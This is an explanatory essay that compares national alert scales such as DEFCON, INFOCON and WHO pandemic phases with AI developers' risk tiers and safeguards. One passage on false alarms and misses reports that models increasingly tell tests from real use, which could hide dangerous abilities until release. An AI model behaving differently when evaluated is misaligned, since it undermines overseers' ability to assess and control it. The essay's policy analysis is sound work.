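# What Graded National Threat-Level Systems Reveal About Designing AI Risk Tiers

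## Alert levels and AI risk tiers: what is being compared

A threat-level system is a scale with a few ordered steps, on which an authority grades a danger or its own preparation for one. Governments have built such scales for nuclear war, terrorism, epidemics and cyberattacks. Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable AI models have written their own scales, which sort models by how much harm they could help cause and attach safeguards to each grade. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document during 2025, and noted that most of this risk management is still voluntary.

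National threat-level scales and AI risk tiers serve different purposes, so some lessons from the national scales will not apply to the AI ones. The national scales still look like a good source of lessons because they are older and some of them failed publicly.

### The terms

An *alert level* is one step on a published or internal scale that grades a current danger or the state of preparation for it. "Orange" on the old American terrorism scale was an alert level. A *trigger* is an action or duty that takes effect because the scale has reached a given level. A level can have hardly any triggers and simply provide information, though people tend to confuse the two.

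An *AI risk tier* is a predefined category that links a model's dangerous capability or expected harm to required safeguards. In *Risk Tiers*, a 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues argued that tiers force a company to decide in advance which risks it considers unacceptable and to commit to a response. A company that waits until the model is finished has to make the same decision when it has a product ready to sell.

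The memo's preferred measure is expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood and severity. In its example, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm might be acceptable but a 95% chance might not, while the limit for a serious harm might be somewhere between 1% and 5%. For many AI risks, nobody can yet make such estimates precisely enough, so companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, found these thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies, usually described in a sentence or two. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful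 help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

As Caputo and colleagues point out, a test of a model's capabilities does not measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. It also shows only the minimum the model can do, because a more skilful tester might get more out of the same model.

A *false alarm* is a level raised when no harm was coming, and a *miss* is a level left low when harm was coming. Both are hard to establish. President George W. Bush's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002), which created the American colour scale, states that no level could guarantee that an attack would not happen. So an attack in a week of "Guarded" does not prove that the level was wrong, just as rain does not prove that a forecast of a 20% chance was wrong. A quiet month at "High" does not prove a false alarm either, since the extra guards may have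 deterred the attackers.

The terms "false alarm" and "miss" apply only loosely to AI tiers. A false alarm is a model kept under heavy safeguards it did not need, and a miss is a dangerous model released without them. Several companies knowingly risked false alarms in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Misses are harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

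### The national scales

The Homeland Security Advisory System (HSAS) was the American terrorism scale from 2002 to 2011, with five colours from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). It rated the risk of a terrorist attack, which President Bush defined as including both the probability of an attack and its gravity. Officials were to set the rating by judgement, not calculation. Each colour came with protective measures, which the Congressional Research Service (2005) described as mandatory for federal departments and agencies; they were voluntary for states, cities and companies. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which issues notices about specific threats and gives each notice an expiry date.

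The United Kingdom has five terrorism threat levels: low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a body of analysts within the security service MI5, sets the level for international terrorism. Each level corresponds to a likelihood of attack, from highly unlikely at "low" to highly likely in the near future at "critical".

DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, is a scale of how ready US military forces are to fight, from 5 (normal peacetime readiness) to 1 (the highest readiness). It indicates only indirectly how close war is, though films tend to treat it as a direct measure.

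The World Health Organization (WHO) used to announce numbered phases for influenza pandemics. The best-known version, from 2009, ran from 1 to 6 and tracked how far a new virus had spread among people. WHO dropped it in 2013. WHO raises its formal alarm separately, by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations.

Cyber alert levels are a looser group. A typical one is the five-colour alert level of the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit that serves state and local governments. The Center uses a formula to calculate the colour.

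### The AI tiers

Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this type, built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. ASL-1 was for models that clearly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the company's models at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a low level of autonomy. The company planned to define ASL-4 and higher levels later. It used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI uses nearly the same threshold for "severe harm".

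Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used ASL names only for safeguards it already has in place. For future models, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and the automation of research.

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines High as an ability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and requires safeguards before release. Critical means an ability that creates a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in September 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting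 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) still used High and Critical in November.

Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In the wording that METR reproduces, a model that reaches a CCL may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no mitigations. That harm could come from misuse, machine-learning research, or misalignment, in which the model pursues goals its makers did not intend. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which give earlier warning.

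The labels are easy to confuse because the same word means different things in different systems. "Severe" was the top level of the American colour scale but is second from the top in Britain. "High" was the second-highest of the five American levels and is the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds. "Critical" in Britain means that an attack is highly likely soon, whereas at OpenAI it means that a model has a certain ability, whether or not anyone plans to misuse it.

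| System | What it rates | Levels | Who sets it | Public? | In use, December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSAS (US) | Risk of terrorist attack | 5 | Attorney General; from 2003, Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes, case by case | No, ended 2011 |
| NTAS (US) | Specific terrorist threats | 2 grades of alert, plus bulletins | Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes | Yes |
| UK threat levels | Likelihood of terrorist attack | 5 | JTAC, for international terrorism | Yes | Yes |
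| DEFCON (US) | Readiness of US forces | 5 | US defense leadership | No | Yes |
| WHO pandemic phases (2009) | Spread of a new influenza virus | 6 | WHO Director-General | Yes | No, dropped 2013 |
| Cyber alert level, Center for Internet Security (US) | Malicious activity against networks | 5 | The Center, a non-profit | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's thresholds and ASLs | A model's abilities (thresholds); safeguards around it (ASLs) | 4 thresholds; ASL numbering open-ended | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with redactions | Yes; ASLs for present safeguards only |
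| OpenAI's High and Critical | A model's abilities in three areas | 2 per area | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Yes | Yes, under revision |
| Google DeepMind's TCLs and CCLs | A model's abilities in several areas | 2 kinds | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes |

For the AI companies, "public" applies mainly to the scale itself and to models on release. A model that a company uses only internally can remain undisclosed for longer. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly.

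### Rating an environment, rating a product

Most of the national scales rate a changing environment, and a state body or, in WHO's case, an organisation of states sets the level. The Center for Internet Security is private, but it long did this work with federal money. An AI tier rates a product, and the product's maker sets it.

A national threat level can rise and fall within weeks as the environment changes, for example when a terrorist cell forms and the police then arrest its members. A model's abilities stay much the same after training ends, although new tools and further training can add to them. Mostly, testers learn more about the abilities it already has. Ratings therefore tend to rise from one model to the next, and there is little reason for a given model's rating to fall.

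In 2023, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if biological or cyber defences improved or if the dangerous information became widely available anyway. Anthropic did not count the spread of other companies' models, since that would have let every developer excuse itself by pointing at the others. OpenAI used a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, for its lower biological threshold. With a fixed baseline, most changes that make the world safer or more dangerous don't affect a model's tier.

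The raters also have very different powers. JTAC cannot stop an attack by raising the threat level, which works only through the people who act on it, such as police officers and stadium managers. A company that rates its own AI model also controls that model, so it can filter the model's answers, limit who uses it, keep it in-house or stop training it. An AI trigger could therefore be much stronger than anything attached to a terrorism alert. But a high rating also delays the company's own sales, a loss that JTAC's analysts never face.

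Product safety is a closer parallel to AI risk tiers than any alert scale when it comes to who sets the limit and who shows that it is met. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, a government agency commonly defines the acceptable risk, and the maker must show that its product meets that standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires operators to show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. AI developers mostly set the limit themselves and also show that they meet it. Caputo and colleagues call who sets the tiers a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies. Under the EU's code of practice, as METR quotes it, signatories must now define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has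 not reached, but they still largely decide where to draw the lines.

A product rating also has to reflect the environment to some extent. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is more dangerous where there are many willing novices and few controls on laboratory supplies. Caputo and colleagues therefore want tiers to take account of what likely attackers can do and of the wider risk environment, with government AI safety institutes supplying information that companies lack. If companies did this, an AI tier would become partly an alert level, because it would have to change when outside conditions changed, even if the model stayed the same.

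### Biosafety levels, the model for ASLs

Anthropic modelled ASLs loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, not on an alert scale. Biosafety levels are standards for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. The lowest of the four levels covers work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. The highest covers work with agents such as Ebola virus, in sealed laboratories where staff typically wear suits with their own air supply.

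Biosafety levels grade containment rather than warn of events. A laboratory's level depends on the organism and the work, and it stays in force for as long as the laboratory keeps the organism, however likely an outbreak seems. Anthropic made the parallel explicit in a footnote to its 2023 policy, where "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, although people might loosely call a model an "ASL-3 model". The company dropped the loose sense in October 2024.

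This limits what the history of public alerts can teach about ASLs. A warning colour that never changes stops working if people tire of it. An ASL can stay the same for two years without this problem, because people don't use it to decide whether to travel next week and its safeguards don't depend on public attention. An unnecessary ASL still wastes money, slows releases, and leads to refusals that annoy legitimate users. Lessons about design should carry over better, such as how to word a level so that two people would apply it the same way, how much evidence should be needed to change it, and whether anything happens when it changes.

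The biosafety model does not fit AI very well either. Anthropic noted that the highest biosafety levels include pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. AI companies also sell access to their models, while laboratories keep pathogens contained. The 2023 policy therefore needed one list of measures for containment, including protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run), and another for deployment, which has no real counterpart in a biosafety laboratory.

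AI risk tiers do include one kind of warning. Under the 2023 policy, the company tested its models for "warning signs" of the next level so that it could have stronger safeguards ready before a model needed them. Google DeepMind's TCLs serve a similar purpose. Both work as alarms and can produce false alarms or misses, but they mainly alert the developer's staff.

ASLs now name safeguards already in place, which makes them more like DEFCON than like terrorism alerts. DEFCON levels also describe what the US military has done to prepare, but they don't indicate how likely the danger is.

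## Scales of readiness: DEFCON and military cyber conditions

In 1958 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, graded danger and preparation on separate scales. Its warnings graded the threat of air attack. White meant that an attack did not seem near, yellow that one was probable, and red that one was imminent or under way. Its readiness conditions set out how prepared its forces had to be, including how many fighter aircraft had to be able to take off within minutes. NORAD defined both scales in one regulation, but they could change independently. For example, a commander could put every crew on alert when no attack looked likely.

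DEFCON is a scale of readiness, though even specialist accounts confuse it with a scale of threat. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) calls it a ranking of the "perceived nuclear threat level" and then quotes the founding memo, which is about "progressive readiness". The difference matters because a commander can check readiness by counting aircraft and crews, while a threat level depends on guesses about what an enemy intends. But an outsider can learn very little from a readiness level about why the commander chose it.

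### How DEFCON works

Graded conditions save time in a crisis. When NORAD wanted more fighters on alert during the Middle East crisis of 1958, it had to send messages to each commander specifying how many and where. Its new regulation attached a standard requirement to every condition, so NORAD only had to declare the condition.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, then extended the idea to all the major US commands. They approved the DEFCON system on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. Until then the conditions had varied from command to command, which, as NORAD wrote at the time, could have led to "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". Because NORAD answered to two governments, it could not simply adopt an American scale. It kept its own conditions for the time being and translated them when dealing with the Joint Chiefs.

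The military gave each condition a second name for use in exercises, so that nobody would mistake a drill for a real order.

| Condition | General meaning | Exercise name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal peacetime readiness | Fade Out | Routine operations |
| DEFCON 4 | Normal readiness, with a closer intelligence watch | Double Take | The nuclear bomber and missile force for much of the Cold War |
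| DEFCON 3 | Increased readiness | Round House | US forces worldwide, October 1973 |
| DEFCON 2 | Further increased readiness | Fast Pace | The nuclear bomber and missile force, October 1962 |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness | Cocked Pistol | Never declared |

The original system also had a "Defense Emergency" above DEFCON 1. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes a later version with two emergency conditions, for use once enemy missiles are in the air.

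The president and the secretary of defense order changes in DEFCON. Under emergency procedures issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979), those orders pass through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders. An order can cover all US forces, one branch or one region, so there is often no single American DEFCON level. Commanders have also sometimes raised the level for their own units. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* counts at least a dozen limited alerts since 1959 and only four worldwide ones. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a fight over pruning a tree, US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3 and the rest of the military did not.

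When the level changes, each command carries out a plan that its staff wrote in advance. In Korea, trucks moved artillery and ammunition to bunkers near the border, and air-defense missile bases switched to ground targets. Bruce Blair, who later became a scholar of nuclear command, was on duty in an underground missile control post in Montana when the order for DEFCON 3 came in October 1973. He and his fellow officer decoded the message, verified it with the other posts in their squadron and made sure the blast doors were shut. Each then took a launch key and an authentication card from a safe and laid them on the console, where they stayed through every change of shift. Blair told Smithsonian magazine that this put the crew in the right frame of mind and would save a little time if a launch order came, since an officer might forget the combination to his padlock.

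Readiness conditions can also give forces powers that have little to do with how fast a unit can move. Until mid-1959, American fighters carrying nuclear rockets could cross into Canada only during a yellow or red warning, when NORAD judged an attack at least probable. A new agreement then let them cross whenever NORAD's commander declared a high enough state of readiness, so permission came to depend on a decision about NORAD's own forces rather than a judgement about the enemy.

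### Three alerts

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, most US forces went to DEFCON 3. According to Sherwin's *Gambling with armageddon* (2020), General Thomas Power raised Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, to DEFCON 2 at 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the naval blockade of Cuba began. At that level the command had more than nine-tenths of its weapons ready to launch within an hour, including some 1,479 aircraft and 182 missiles. It kept an eighth of its bombers in the air at any time, about 65 aircraft on average. The alert lasted until 15 November, more than two weeks after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

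Sherwin calls this the only time anyone has instituted DEFCON 2. That seems true of the Cold War's nuclear crises but not of regional alerts. In January 1991, the captain of the battleship USS *Wisconsin* announced that the ship was at DEFCON 2 for the war against Iraq. A reporter on board saw one officer turn to a spy novel to find out what that meant.

In October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote that Moscow might send troops to enforce a ceasefire. American intelligence had also reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. On the night of 24 October, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a small group of officials ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide, without President Nixon taking part. A suspected Soviet shipment of nuclear weapons to Egypt may also have contributed to the decision. JTA reported that CIA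 briefings declassified in 2016 link the shipment to the alert. A missile crew or a Soviet analyst could not have learned from the DEFCON level alone which of these worries lay behind it.

Blair says Kissinger "had no clue" about the specific operations involved in the DEFCON 3 alert he had ordered. Those operations put hundreds of thousands of people into motion. According to Blair, a president who has second thoughts about a worldwide alert can cancel it but cannot fine-tune it.

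On 11 September 2001 the Pentagon ordered DEFCON 3, a worldwide nuclear-era alert, although the military knew it was a poor response to hijacked airliners. Blair says that in the first hours officials seized on it as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of American bases. The order also triggered the rest of the DEFCON 3 plans, which restricted the movements of the president and vice president, closed the blast doors at NORAD's bunker in Cheyenne Mountain and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert. The military had a separate scale for protecting bases from terrorists, the Force Protection Condition, but in the confusion officials used DEFCON, which had the fastest and best-rehearsed plans.

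### How an alert looks from the other side

An adversary can watch bombers disperse and ships put to sea, so raising readiness also sends a message. Air Force historian Jerome Martin told Smithsonian magazine that the 1976 Korean alert had both of the effects normally expected of a DEFCON change, making the forces readier and showing that the United States might act. Power also seems to have wanted the Soviets to hear his alert in 1962. He broadcast it over unscrambled radio channels that Moscow could listen to, according to JFK+50's *SAC Orders Alert to DEFCON-2* (2015).

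Preparing to survive an attack looks much like preparing to launch one. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes an "almost reflexive" American reliance on displays of force in the 1950s and early 1960s. This worried allies too, and in 1959 Canadian officials feared that flights by nuclear-armed American bombers might start a war.

It is hard to establish whether the signals worked. The Soviets sent no troops to Egypt after the 1973 alert, but the alert may not be the reason. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, describe Brezhnev's letter as a bluff and the American response as an overreaction that disconcerted the Soviets but did not move them to act. If they are right, Brezhnev had never planned to send troops, so the alert did not prevent an intervention.

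In October 1969, Nixon secretly told the Pentagon to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces. The planners looked for measures that the Soviets would readily notice, that needed no consultation with allies and that the government could explain away to the public. Strategic Air Command flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a time. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, Nixon meant to show Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever it took to end the war in Vietnam. Moscow gave no help with Vietnam, and Burr and Kimball suggest that the Soviets may have found the alert pointless or not credible because the two countries were not in a crisis with each other.

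The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes State Department historians as finding "no definitive explanation" for the alert in the records. If historians with access to the files cannot settle what the signal meant, it is not surprising that the Soviets did not respond as Nixon hoped.

### Accidents that alerts make possible

Sagan's larger concern is what happens inside a military on alert. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied the organisations that handle nuclear weapons, including their habits, faulty equipment and plans made for other occasions, whereas much earlier deterrence theory treated each country as one rational actor.

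One of Sagan's cases is a missile test at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. When DEFCON 3 began in October 1962, an Atlas missile there was awaiting a previously scheduled test flight. Crews fitted nuclear warheads to the missiles around it as part of the alert, but nobody cancelled the test. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, the base launched the unarmed missile over the Pacific. Leaders in Washington were watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba and knew nothing about the launch. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), which reprints Sagan's account, adds that Moscow luckily had no early-warning satellite in orbit to see it.

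The alert made a normally harmless test dangerous by arming the missiles nearby and giving the Soviets more reason to expect an attack.

The same week, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a black bear. The base was temporarily hosting nuclear weapons. The guard's alarm set off alarms at other airfields, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring mistake sounded the wrong one. "They were supposed to have a sabotage alarm, instead the Klaxon went off," Sagan told Racket. The klaxon meant that a Soviet attack had begun, so the pilots started their engines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* says they had live nuclear weapons on board. A commander telephoned Duluth to check, then drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them from taking off.

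The alert had nothing to do with the bear or the bad wiring, but it gave pilots less reason to doubt the klaxon.

Alerts can also wear out the people whose readiness they are meant to improve. Ed MacNeil flew a two-man nuclear bomber from Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire during the 1973 alert. He and his navigator received their secret war orders at 7 a.m. The rules required each man to keep the other in sight until guards took over the loaded aircraft that evening, so neither could sleep, or go to the toilet alone. By MacNeil's account, they had slept less than two hours in the previous 36. If the crisis had worsened, they would probably have had to fly to another base in poor weather, with the heaviest load he had ever carried.

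None of these episodes led to war, so they can't show how large the risk of war was. They do show that raising the DEFCON level reduces the danger of a surprise attack but increases the danger of a mistake. The person who orders the change may see only the first effect. Burr and Kimball argue that high alerts became rare after 1962 partly because leaders on both sides had been frightened by how close they had come to war.

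### INFOCON: from watching for intruders to restoring systems

The Pentagon's scale for its computer networks was called INFOCON, short for information operations condition. It began as a scale of threats, and common descriptions still define its lower levels that way. INFOCON 5 means no apparent hostile activity, INFOCON 4 means an increased risk of attack, and INFOCON 3 means someone has identified a risk. At each step, defenders react to what they have noticed by monitoring networks more closely or reviewing the security of important systems.

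That works badly against an intruder nobody notices. A skilled attacker may spend months in a network while the level stays at its lowest, because the attacker hides the evidence that would lead defenders to raise it. By the time they raise it, the attacker may have altered many machines.

In 2006 US Strategic Command, which then oversaw the defence of military networks, rebuilt the scale around readiness. Administrators now had to record a system's known good state, compare the running system with that record, and restore it on a schedule, more often at higher levels. Restoring a machine removes an intruder's changes whether or not anyone has found them. Commanders could also raise the level before an important operation, even without signs of an attack. The new numbering, from 5 down to 1, matched DEFCON's.

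After the reform, defenders tracked when they had last restored the system instead of trying to determine whether an enemy was in the network, which they often could not do. But if the record already contained the intruder's software, restoring the machine would put it back, and an intruder who had come in through an unrepaired flaw could use that flaw again. Frequent restoration also takes staff time and interrupts work. The Pentagon has since replaced INFOCON with the Cyber Operations Condition, or CYBERCON.

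### When "ASL" stopped describing models

The Pentagon had already given another scale a name that described protection when it renamed THREATCON the Force Protection Condition in June 2001. People had confused the old name with State Department terminology. Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024, when it stopped applying ASL names to models and kept them only for safeguards. In the same update, it introduced separate capability thresholds. Anthropic said it wanted to match safeguards to particular abilities instead of broad categories of model.

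Anthropic's policy of May 2025 kept separate standards for deployment and for security against theft, and a capability threshold could require one or both. A model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon had to meet the ASL-3 standard for both. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic had to meet only the ASL-3 security standard, but the company also had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. A model could therefore be at different levels for different purposes, much as Strategic Air Command and the rest of the military were at different alert levels in 1962.

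This has practical advantages. Anthropic's staff can check whether a filter or an access control is in place more easily than they can establish everything a model can do. The company can also strengthen protection before it has settled what the model can do. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed that threshold. Like the INFOCON reform, this approach removes the need to prove a danger before protecting against it.

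But outsiders then learn less from the label. Two models may run under ASL-3 safeguards, one because it clearly helps novices make weapons and the other because its tests were inconclusive. Anyone who reads "ASL-3" as a measure of danger will treat them as equally dangerous.

The level can even fall as the danger rises, which would mislead anyone judging the danger by the safeguards alone. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, creating a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

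The protection behind a label can change too. The same May 2025 update removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference. That may well be right, but the update kept the ASL-3 name while reducing what ASL-3 security covered.

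AI companies have less reason to worry about the signalling risks seen with DEFCON. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not look like preparation for an attack, so stronger safeguards are unlikely to frighten a rival into a dangerous response. The problem Blair described seems more likely to recur, since an executive who approves a higher safety level may not know everything the change will do, such as which legitimate researchers a new filter will shut out.

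NORAD's old arrangement suggests that publishing the danger and the protection side by side would recover most of the lost information. The 2025 policy partly did this by committing the company to publishing summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards whenever it deployed a model. A reader could then learn how close the company thought the model was to each threshold and which safeguards it was using.

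## Pandemic phases and the missing measure of severity

The World Health Organization's 2009 pandemic scale used a single number from 1 to 6 to describe how far a new influenza virus had spread, and governments used the same number to decide how far to take their preparations. NORAD had kept these two functions separate. The WHO phase did not depend on how ill the virus made people, and in 2009 a virus from which most people recovered without treatment reached the top phase.

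### What the six phases measured

WHO drew up its first pandemic phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005. In 2009 it kept six phases so that countries could fit the new advice into their existing plans, but it based them on events that observers could verify.

| Phase | What observers had to find | WHO's estimate of the chance of a pandemic | Main action for countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reports of animal influenza viruses infecting people | Uncertain | Write and rehearse plans |
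| 2 | An animal influenza virus that has infected people | Uncertain | Write and rehearse plans |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain community-level outbreaks | Uncertain | Write and rehearse plans |
| 4 | Verified spread between people that can sustain community-level outbreaks | Medium to high | Contain the virus where it appears; get ready elsewhere |
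| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks of the same virus in at least two countries in one WHO region | High to certain | Carry out national plans; elsewhere, prepare to respond soon |
| 6 | The phase 5 criteria, plus such outbreaks in at least one country in another WHO region | Pandemic in progress | As for phase 5 |

A community-level outbreak spreads through the general population, not just within a household or hospital ward. WHO divides the world into six regions, one of which covers all of the Americas. The world could therefore remain at phase 5 with outbreaks in every country from Canada to Argentina, and a single sustained outbreak in Portugal would then move it to phase 6.

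WHO knew that the danger of a pandemic depended on more than its spread. It wrote in the guidance that the phases corresponded only loosely to risk, and it planned a separate assessment that would grade severity as mild, intermediate or severe. The assessment would use evidence such as the share of patients who died and any unusual complications. WHO expected this evidence to be scarce early in a pandemic, which is a good reason for keeping it out of the phase criteria.

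But phase 6, the top phase, covered pandemics of very different severity. The pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 would all have met its criteria, yet WHO estimates that the first killed 20 to 50 million people and the other two killed 1 to 4 million each.

The phase numbers were also easy to misread as a measure of severity. An April explainer by Medical Xpress (2009) described a phase 5 virus as "causing even bigger outbreaks", although the criteria required an outbreak to be sustained in the community but set no minimum size.

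### From phase 3 to phase 6

In April 2009, laboratories found an H1N1 influenza virus of swine origin in patients from California and Mexico. WHO's pandemic alert was already at phase 3 because of H5N1, a bird flu virus that occasionally infected people. On 25 April, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the first under the International Health Regulations.

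Chan raised the phase to 4 on 27 April. WHO cited evidence that the virus was passing between people and could cause community-level outbreaks. By then, countries had reported 73 confirmed cases: 40 in the United States, 26 in Mexico, six in Canada and one in Spain. WHO also judged that the virus had spread too far to contain, although containment was the main action in its own guidance for phase 4.

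Two days later Chan raised the alert to phase 5 because the virus was spreading steadily in two countries in the same region, Mexico and the United States. There were 148 confirmed cases worldwide, in nine countries.

Nobody could have rated the severity reliably that week. Mexico had confirmed 26 cases and seven deaths, a crude death rate of 27% among confirmed cases and about ten times the estimate for the 1918 pandemic. The United States had confirmed 91 cases and one death, or about 1%. Mexican laboratories had mostly tested people who were already very ill, so the Mexican rate was far too high, but nobody knew by how much.

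By the middle of May the disease looked milder. At WHO's annual assembly that month, several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, asked WHO to consider severity before declaring phase 6. WHO officials said they would look at the criteria but later applied them as written.

Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June. By then, countries had reported 28,774 confirmed cases and 144 deaths, and the virus was spreading through communities outside the Americas. Australia alone had more than 1,000 confirmed cases. Chan told reporters that the great majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully, and that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least at first. "Moderate" was not one of the three grades in the guidance, and most governments had based their plans on the phase anyway.

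### The dispute over phase 6

Before the pandemic, some European governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. Critics called them "sleeping contracts". WHO had kept its own decision about vaccine production separate from the phases because making a vaccine takes months, but it did not control what governments signed.

Many countries ended up with far more vaccine than they used. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than one person in ten, and cancelled 50 million of the doses in January 2010. The phase was only part of the reason. Officials had expected everyone to need two doses, but trials in autumn 2009 showed that one was enough for most people. Many people also declined the vaccine.

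Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health subcommittee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of pushing WHO into a false alarm. The assembly's report, written by the British politician Paul Flynn and published in June 2010, criticised WHO and national governments for secrecy, wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

At the same time, the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The reporters found that some of the scientists behind WHO's 2004 advice on antiviral drugs and vaccines had also done paid work for companies that made them, and that WHO had not published these conflicts of interest. WHO also kept secret the names of the emergency committee members who advised Chan on the phases. The investigation did not show that anyone had declared phase 6 to sell vaccine.

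WHO added to the suspicion in early May 2009, when it removed from its website a description of an influenza pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. Critics took this as proof that WHO had loosened its definition of a pandemic to fit a mild virus. WHO answered, correctly, that the description had never been part of its formal criteria, which it had settled before the outbreak, but the public had reason to believe the website.

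Chan replied to the *BMJ* that commercial interests had played no part in her decisions. She argued that the spread of the virus had met fixed criteria, which would have been hard to manipulate whatever anyone's motive. She said the committee's membership had been kept secret to protect its members from outside pressure. WHO released their names when it declared the pandemic over in August 2010.

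Chan's argument about fixed criteria is fairly strong, because the evidence for phase 6 was public and a dishonest official would have had trouble fabricating outbreaks in Australia. But the argument only addresses the charge that she misapplied the scale, whereas the governments that had asked for a measure of severity were objecting to the scale itself.

A committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, then reviewed WHO's conduct. In its final report of May 2011, the committee found no evidence of wrongdoing and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence. But it faulted WHO for keeping the names secret, handling the change to the website badly, and lacking a consistent measure of severity that people could understand. It also called the six-phase structure needlessly complex. The committee had already asked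 WHO in March 2011 to simplify its description of a pandemic and to assess severity (Medical Xpress, 2013).

"Mild" was not quite right either. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the virus, but most victims never had a test. A team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated roughly 280,000 deaths in the first year, about four-fifths of them among people under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people. A single severity grade would have hidden this age difference, which mattered in deciding whom to vaccinate first.

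### Loosening the link between phase and action

In 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It defined the pandemic phase as a "period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype", no longer counting countries or regions. The definition also omits severity, which WHO instead included in the global risk assessment that the phases are supposed to reflect.

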